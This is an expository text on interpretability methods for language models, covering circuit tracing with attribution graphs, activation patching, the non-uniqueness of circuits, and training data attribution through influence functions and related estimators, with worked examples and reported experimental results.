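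People then label the remaining features and merge those with similar roles into groups, or "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Labels can also be wrong. For additions of two numbers below 100, they could check every feature on all 10,000 problems, which few subjects allow. They found that a feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

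### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by memorising a similar sentence. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Both lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut alongside this two-step route, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

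After settling the labels and groups, they tested the graph in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

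Part of this agreement follows from how the tests are set up. They keep attention frozen and apply the graph's own connection strengths, so if A activates B in the graph, inhibiting A will almost certainly weaken B. The informative results are the effects further along, such as B's effect on C, and especially the change in the model's output.

In the most telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the middle step. They drew a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching applied to labelled groups of features. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have made it name California's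 capital.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how misleading inhibition alone can be. Yavuz set twelve neurons of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to zero while it answered multiple-choice questions about capitals. The right answer's lead over the wrong one shrank by 27%, while disabling twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular country. The California swap is much better evidence of content because it produced a specific new answer.

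The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributed to "Austin" in the undisturbed run. The researchers pushed the activation of "Texas" below zero and chose how strongly to activate "California", and a strong enough push along one route can override another. They also needed stronger activations when they replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state. They suggest that the features for such places may fit less naturally into the circuit.

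### Missing pieces

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts.

One reason is that error nodes have no inputs, so a route that reaches one can't continue back to the prompt. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Even in a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as an example of their better transcoder, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

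The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. An ordinary graph of a correct answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan would therefore omit these features. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", much as patching uses a second prompt for comparison.

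Interventions often have to be unnaturally strong. Setting a feature group to zero may barely change the output, so the standard test in one of Ameisen and colleagues' case studies multiplied the activations by −1. One group had a visible effect only at −5. When they inserted a feature from another prompt, they often used activations well above its usual level. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the intervention has to outweigh the rest. They may be right, but a change that appears only at −5 is better evidence of the direction of a feature's effect than of its normal size.

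As a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect in the model, which is quite good. However, the frozen copy did worse on long chains in a separate test. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the copy and in the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies then grew from layer to layer.

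A cross-layer feature can also skip the steps in a long chain. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a route with seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that the penalty on active features can lead the transcoder to replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. If the same bias affects the Dallas graph, the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because it could be a flattened chain. The "Texas" step is more believable, because it appeared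 despite the bias.

### Why the model looked there

Frozen attention causes the most trouble when the answer is in the prompt. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, a graph of "Kampala [1]" could show "Kampala" passing from the document to the answer, but it probably wouldn't show why the heads attended to that word and not "Uganda".

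Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this. Before a head divides up its attention, it gives each pair of positions a score, computed from the vector x_q at the position that is looking and the vector x_k at the position it looks at. If each vector is a sum of features, with activations a_i and b_j and directions v_i and u_j, the score splits into one term per pair of features:

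score = x_qᵀ W x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W u_j)

(The full version also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors.) A large term means that the head attended because of one particular pair of features. The method also records how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

For Aunt Sally, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", only where these heads computed their scores, the model switched to generic aunt names. The switch required removing the features in roughly 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of the remaining heads was frozen, probably because some heads otherwise act as backups.

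Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original graph could only connect the "B" in the prompt with the "B" in the answer. Using the new method, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to whatever carries a "correct answer" feature. To check this, they suppressed the feature on option B and added it to A or C.

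To tell the heads apart, Kamath and colleagues gave up linear connections through the MLP layers. They replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which split up the vector at each layer instead of imitating the MLP's computation. A position's score also doesn't fully determine how much attention it gets, because that depends on the other positions' scores too. A head may attend to "Kampala" partly because every other word scored low, and the method can't yet automatically identify the cases where this matters.

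Draye and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the complexity by fine-tuning a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, the model performs almost as well as before, and its attribution graphs have fewer components between one feature and the next. As with sparse training, the graphs describe the modified model rather than the original.

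### One behaviour, several circuits

If a network should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, P and Q, is on, it can compute either "P or Q, but not both" or "P without Q, or Q without P". Both methods give the same output for every input, so testing the outputs can't show which one the network uses.

Examining a network's internals may not single out one explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and apply the field's usual tests to each. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. They also tested candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between runs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Several algorithms passed perfectly, and a single algorithm could match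 several parts of the network's activations. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it, and by these tests the explanation of a network isn't identifiable.

Separate networks can also learn different circuits for the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that all learned to track, with perfect accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In a test that swapped activations between runs, the smallest set that carried the answer had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in 1.

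One reply is that there are many circuits, but they are not rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A search that returns different circuits for different sets of prompts may therefore only be sampling from a family of equivalents. This resembles degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job. The reply is convincing if the goal is only to know what function the model computes, but it is less help in deciding which units to disable. The paper also leaves open whether circuits made of features, like those in attribution graphs, behave the same way.

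A related problem is that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees of stability to address this. A stable result is easier to reproduce and check, but it isn't necessarily right, since a biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time.

Yavuz measured the problem in pre-trained models. In a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons made a larger model answer a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba", the answer to the first step, instead of "Scar". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three small models and replaced the activations of twelve selected neurons with those from the first step alone. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve.

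| Model | Questions where all twelve neurons flip the answer | Of these, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each flip it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

An answer counts as flipped when the model scores the intermediate step, such as "Simba", above the correct answer. Random neurons never flipped an answer. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. A claim that "these twelve neurons" produce the answer would therefore overstate how many the intervention needs. It would also imply that only one set works, but in more than half of the successful cases there was more than one.

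Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this is a hypothesis that still needs independent testing.

A model sometimes reaches an answer through more than one circuit, so there isn't always a single circuit to find. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one route from Jordan's name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Disabling either route clearly weakened the answer "basketball" but left the other route mostly intact.

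An attribution graph handles parallel routes better than a search for the smallest sufficient set, because it includes every active feature until pruning starts. The objection still applies, though, since a different transcoder gives a different graph of the same run, as the Copenhagen example showed. Both graphs reproduce the output exactly because error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses. Interventions can rule out some of these graphs, but how many would remain for a model the size of Haiku is an open question.

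### Replications, costs and reach

Other groups have reproduced the basic method. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. The researchers studied how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, a task whose circuit Hanna and colleagues had partly worked out in 2023. The copy matched 59% of tokens, in line with Anthropic's results.

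Many of the features were interpretable. Some activated just before the larger numbers in a sequence, including prices and a date in Roman numerals. But the neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied adjust to the starting year, promoting later years and suppressing earlier ones. Goodfire's top-ranked feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The replication supports the claim that the method finds interpretable features, but it is weaker evidence that the method recovers how the computation is divided within the model.

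Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, hosts further replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Anthropic took part, so these aren't fully independent checks. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs and runs the interventions for any model with trained transcoders. Neuronpedia lists public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, so a student can trace a small open model without training anything. As with patching, an outsider can't trace a commercial model without its weights.

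Training a new transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours, or about 160 days, for one with 9 billion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model behind "Kampala [1]", is close to the larger size. The transcoder then works for any number of prompts, but someone has to read, label and group the features for each new graph. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

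Each graph explains one token of one output. The frozen attention and the error nodes are specific to one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs only locally valid. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in at least the context studied. The Dallas experiments are good evidence that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step on that prompt. The Oakland graph has the same structure, which suggests the mechanism is more general, but two prompts can't establish that Haiku uses it for every city.

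The transcoder's weights connect features independently of any prompt, so in principle they could provide a general circuit, but many strong connections join features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues removed enough of these to make sense of most of the remaining connections by restricting the analysis to features active in two-digit addition. Ordinary language is harder. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Yavuz found a similar limit with his groups of neurons, which had much the same effect when he rephrased a question but a much weaker one when he asked about something else.

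## Tracing an output to training data

Patching and circuit tracing can show which parts of a model produced "Kampala", but not how the model's weights got their values. Those values come from training, so a full explanation also has to include the training texts, such as the encyclopedia pages and news reports that mention Uganda's capital. Training data attribution estimates how the output would change if some of those texts had been missing or had counted for more.

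### Retraining without one example

The ideal experiment is to remove one page from the training data, train the model again and compare how strongly the old and new models favour "Kampala". Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. It takes one training run per page, and few organisations can afford even one run of a large language model.

Chance also affects the comparison. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, and changing either can alter the output more than removing a single page does. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give this sensitivity as one reason researchers increasingly question leave-one-out retraining even as an ideal. Averaging over several runs reduces the noise but multiplies the computation needed.

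Researchers can run the experiment on groups of examples if the model is small. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on 2 million tokens of literary texts. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 examples that an attribution method ranked highest for a generated sentence, and retrained the model from scratch. They did this for only four sentences.

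### A formula in place of retraining

The influence function estimates the result of retraining from the trained model alone. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over n examples. Now give one example, zᵢ, a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) minimises (1/n) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ)

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/n the example drops out.

The estimate needs the gradient ∇L(zᵢ) and the Hessian H. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, the slope of the loss on zᵢ as that weight changes. The Hessian is a table with one number for each pair of weights. These numbers are the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how fast its slopes change, or how curved it is.

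At a minimum, all the slopes of the total loss are zero. They must remain zero as ε changes, so differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Extra weight on an example pushes the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. The Hessian's inverse reduces the push in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a move in such a direction would cost a lot on the other examples. For any output measure f, such as the log-probability of "Kampala", the chain rule gives

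influence of zᵢ on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Multiplying the influence by −1/n predicts the effect of removing the example. If the influence is positive, removing the page should make the model less confident in "Kampala"; if it is negative, removing the page should make the model more confident. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* interprets the scores the same way, but signs differ between papers because many measure the loss instead of the probability.

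In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) compared the estimates with actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images, and the two matched closely. However, that classifier's loss has a single minimum, which training can reach. Training of large networks usually stops before reaching a minimum, and their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so computing H⁻¹ would mean dividing by zero. The usual fix is to add a constant to the curvature. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that such fixes shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

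### The mean of 1, 2 and 6

A model with a single weight θ shows how the formula behaves. Let the training data be 1, 2 and 6, and let the loss on each number z be ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 3.

The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1, so dθ/dε = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 1, from 3 to 2. The actual mean of the remaining values, 1 and 2, is 1.5.

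The formula follows a straight line where the true path is a curve:

θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε) / (1 + ε)

The curve's slope at ε = 0 is 3, as predicted, but the curve gets steeper as the 6 loses weight, because less data determines the mean. Without the 6, the curvature of the remaining loss is 2/3 instead of 1. Dividing the predicted change of −1 by 2/3 gives −1.5, the true change. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, so the error is negligible for removing one page from a million.

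Repetition causes a worse problem, which doesn't disappear in a large corpus. Suppose the data contain the 6 twice.

| Training data | Mean | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 6 | 3.75 | | |
| One 6 removed | 3 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Both removed | 1.5 | −2.25 | −1.13 |

Removing one copy lowers the mean by half as much as removing the single 6 did. The true effects of the two copies add up to 1.5, but removing both lowers the mean by 2.25. With ten copies, the mean is 5.25. Removing one lowers it by 0.07, while removing all ten lowers it by 3.75.

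If thousands of pages state that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, every one of them can have a leave-one-out effect close to zero, because the model can still learn the fact from the others. Similarly, if Suzy and Billy each throw a rock that would have broken a bottle, the bottle still breaks when either rock is taken away. A better approximation of the Hessian wouldn't help, since exact retraining without the page would also show almost no effect. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* covers the influence of whole groups, but somebody still has to decide which pages belong to the group.

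### Cheaper estimates

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 8 billion weights, so its Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. Nobody can store that, let alone invert it.

K-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats each layer separately and exploits the form of its gradient. When a layer multiplies an incoming vector a by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one token is the product of a with g, the slope of the loss at the layer's output. K-FAC therefore approximates the layer's curvature with two much smaller tables:

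H_layer ≈ A ⊗ G, where A is the average of a aᵀ and G is the average of g gᵀ

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of one table multiplies the whole other table. The inverse of A ⊗ G is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this factorization replaces a table of about 280 trillion numbers with two tables that hold 34 million in total. EK-FAC also corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction, which requires another pass through the training data. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to compute the first influence functions at the scale of large language models.

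Other methods simplify further. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the Hessian from how their entries vary together. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and scores each training text by how similar its gradient is to the output's.

A different family of methods follows the training run instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum. TracIn takes saved copies of the model from various points in training, called checkpoints, and adds up gradient similarities:

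TracIn score = Σ_c η_c ∇L(output, θ_c) · ∇L(zᵢ, θ_c)

Here θ_c are the weights at checkpoint c, and η_c is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The sum ignores what later steps do to the lesson. SGD-influence, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse in detail, includes them. If the model saw zᵢ at step s and training ended at step T, the estimated effect of skipping it on the loss for the output is

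η_s ∇L(output, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(zᵢ, θ_s)

Each bracket represents one later training step, which partly overwrites the change. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step keeps 90% of what remains, so about 12% is left after 20 steps. SOURCE also estimates how an example's effect carries through later updates, but it uses an approximation instead of computing each step.

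Datamodels require training many models, each on a random subset of the data, then fitting a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were present. Each example's coefficient is its score. COAR uses a similar method for a model's internal units. TRAK avoids most of the retraining by treating the trained model as if its output were linear in its weights. It represents each example by its gradient, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and solves for the scores directly. It usually averages over a few trained models.

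*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) replaces retraining with small adjustments to the activations of a fixed model. Each adjustment imitates the effect of training on one subset of the data. In the largest setting, the method has to estimate scores for about 11.4 million examples from 1,000 subsets. That is only possible if almost all the scores are zero, so it looks for a solution with few non-zero scores. Dagli and colleagues verified that influence is concentrated in this way in their datasets, but the assumption is less safe for a fact that thousands of pages repeat.

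Berdoz and colleagues measure influence in reverse, from the generated sentence to the training texts. They briefly train the model on the sentence, once to make it more likely and once to make it less likely, and rank the training texts by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. They reason that influence should be roughly symmetrical, so the loss on texts that helped produce the sentence should also change when the model learns or unlearns it.

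### Predicting retrained models, or finding the right text

One of two common tests of these scores, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well they predict a model's output. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output. They then predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that model's subset. The result is the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

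The retrieval test checks whether a tracing method ranks texts known to support the answer near the top, such as sentences stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The usual baseline is BM25, a search engine formula that counts shared words, gives more weight to rare ones, and does not use the model.

A keyword search can therefore pass the retrieval test without identifying what caused the output. If a thousand pages state the fact, every random half of the corpus still contains about 500 of them, and the retrained models all answer "Kampala". The supporting pages would then explain almost none of the variation that the linear datamodeling score measures. But the retrained models may differ because some were trained on more sentences with the phrase "the capital of", or more mentions of Kampala in football results. A method that scores those sentences highly would predict the models'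 outputs well but fail at retrieval, because none of the sentences states the fact.

Current methods are not very good at predicting how retrained models behave. Dagli and colleagues trained models of four sizes and tested scores for 500 passages against 256 subsets of the training data.

| Method | What it compares | Score, 286M weights | Score, 1.38B weights | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Words | 0.08 | 0.09 | 8.3 |
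| GTE | Meaning, by a separate text model | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| LoGRA | Compressed gradients | 0.11 | 0.11 | 52.3 |
| STRIDE | Responses to adjusted activations | 0.16 | 0.17 | 9.9 |

STRIDE does best, but its correlation of 0.17 leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Its training also rewards additive responses, which is the same structure the test measures. At the larger size, GTE does slightly better than LoGRA. GTE compares texts without using the model under study, while LoGRA needs a gradient for every example. Dagli and colleagues partly extrapolated LoGRA's running time at that size because they could not complete the run.

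Berdoz and colleagues use the tail patch, a substitute that needs less compute. It trains the model for one more step on the top-ranked texts and measures how much the probability of the output changes. For sentences from a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, training on the single top text changed the probability by 159% when BM25 chose the text, 134% when their own method did, and 4% when TrackStar did. Random texts changed it by 1.6%. But one step on a near-copy of a sentence will change its probability whether or not the model originally learned it from that text, so the BM25 result is weak evidence of causation. In the retraining experiment on literary texts, removing the examples chosen by their own method did more damage than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar.

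*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes another standard, which is whether the scores help developers make pretraining decisions. It warns that the examples with the most influence in the past aren't necessarily the best to train on next. Usefulness for training the next model is a rather indirect standard for someone who wants to know where "Kampala" came from.

### Whether influential texts state the fact

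Earlier studies of influence functions in pretraining mostly assumed that texts with high scores were relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this assumption with controlled corpora. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removed the sentences that contained it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the remaining sentences. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so an attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

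The models followed the GPT-2 design and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each correct sentence had at least one incorrect counterpart, and the ranking used each text's influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The share of the top ten texts that contained the property varied widely by property. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on the rest, including facts.

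Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the other influential texts. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned both halves of the fact, and another 66% mentioned only one. For "Kampala", that would be about two sentences that mention both Uganda and Kampala, and six or seven that mention only one of them. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common, partly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts. Some sentences contained "capital of" with a different country.

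They consider most of these texts indirectly relevant, which is fair, because a model that has seen "Kampala" more often is more likely to write it, whatever the surrounding text was about. But a fact-checker given such a list would find that most of the sentences don't support the answer.

Removing the evidence also left most of the learned facts intact. Of the facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model had learned 20.5%, or about 660. After the filtering, the second model failed on 261 of those. The filters may have missed sentences that used unusual names, and the model may have guessed from related facts. Filtering also improved some answers. For example, removing "Warsaw" from the training data stopped it from competing with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Such interactions are hard to express as one score per sentence.

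K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. The models were small and each was trained only once, so the percentages may not hold for models like Llama. Results for larger models are broadly similar, though. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025), using models with 7 and 35 billion weights, found documents supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

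### Fifty documents for one fact

Repetition halved the effect in the example with the numbers, and it also makes attribution scores less reliable for real models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts that it could not have learned from any other text. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. They varied how many documents stated each fact and measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked at the top.

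TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero, regardless of how many documents each fact had. The other gradient methods did badly throughout, while BM25 did well because each function had a distinctive name.

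Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

When a model gives the correct token 99% probability, the cross-entropy gradient at that token's logit is about a hundred times smaller than when it gives the token almost no probability. Once a model has learned a fact well, the texts it learned from therefore produce very little gradient on the tokens that state the fact. Averaging over all the tokens in a document then makes those few tokens even harder to detect.

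In a hard setting, with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. Switching the loss to log-odds raised this to 35%, scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

The new scores are better at finding all the documents that could have taught a fact, which is probably what the fact-checker wants for "Kampala". They are not obviously more accurate as estimates of leave-one-out effects. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one changes very little, so a low score is correct.

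The change also helped in a causal test on groups of documents. Using an existing benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from the training data and retrained the model. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 8% with the original TRAK and by 40% when TRAK used log-odds. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so its benefit may depend on the invented documents.

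### Errors in following the training run

Deng and colleagues tested methods that follow the training run against a more modest version of the ideal. They repeated a recorded run exactly, except that they left one example out of one update, and compared the actual change in the loss with each method's estimate. Keeping everything else the same removes most of the noise from random starts and reshuffled data.

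There are three sources of error. The formula may describe a different training procedure from the real one. It also replaces a curved path with a straight line at every step, as in the estimate for the mean of 1, 2 and 6. Rounding and hardware cause the remaining errors, which were small.

Assuming the wrong training procedure mattered a great deal. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Nearly all modern language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step separately for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and measured how well each version ranked examples by their true effect.

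| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the correct optimiser roughly doubles the correlation for the language models. Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because each step is longer, and with the number of steps still to come, because each one adds more error. In tests with small image classifiers, the ranking was nearly perfect for examples from the last few updates.

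This makes it harder to trace basic facts. Uganda's capital has probably appeared in the training data many times by the middle of pretraining, and the earliest appearances are followed by the most training steps. The good correlations come from short runs. For example, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.85 for the AdamW formula on GPT-2, but its run used 512 training sequences in batches of 32, which is only 16 updates.

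### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

If an influence score is right, changing the training data according to it should change the model as predicted. Developers who want a model to refuse more harmful requests could give extra weight to the examples with the most positive influence on refusal and delete those with the most negative. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example questions and answers. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, changed 2.5% of them and retrained the model.

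The main behavior studied was declining questions that nobody can answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. One highly influential training example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer that declined because she is fictional. Deleting such examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weightings didn't help. Rewriting the answers but not the questions worked much better. The model declined more often when the new answers declined, and less often when they gave a response. Rewriting random examples had smaller effects.

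The results for refusing harmful requests show the pattern in numbers. OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, after normal fine-tuning.

| Change to the selected examples | Most positive influence | Most negative influence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
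| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting the most positive examples twice slightly lowered the score, and counting the most negative ones twice slightly raised it, the opposite of what was expected. Rewriting the most positive examples to discourage refusal halved the score. The choice of examples mattered less on another benchmark, where the same rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for the most positive examples and to 0.346 for random ones. Encouraging refusal worsened results on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous, where the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

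Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking finds good places to intervene even where reweighting fails. That seems right, but it doesn't make the score an explanation of the output. An influence function estimates the effect of slightly changing an existing text's weight, whereas rewriting produces a different text with a different gradient. For example, a question about Alice's social security number may be a good place to teach refusal even if it didn't cause past refusals.

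COAR's scores worked well for edits that matched the measurement, but influence scores were unreliable even for deletion, the intervention whose effects influence functions are supposed to predict. This may be partly because deleting a group that makes up 2.5% of the data is much larger than a tiny change to one example, and the remaining data may also teach the same behaviour.

### Matching the words

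A much quicker way to connect an output to training data is to search the data for the output's exact words. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool for its OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds long passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds.

The search is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among 4 trillion tokens takes about 42 comparisons. The search uses neither gradients nor the model's weights.

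Searching the training data for an output's exact words does not test whether the matching text caused the output. If OLMo writes "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the search finds that sentence on a travel website, the website was part of the training data, but the model might have written the same sentence without it. A match is at best a corroborative source, which supports the statement whether or not it helped to cause it. The search also misses texts from which the model learned the fact in other words or another language, and for an answer as short as "Kampala" it would find too many documents to be useful.

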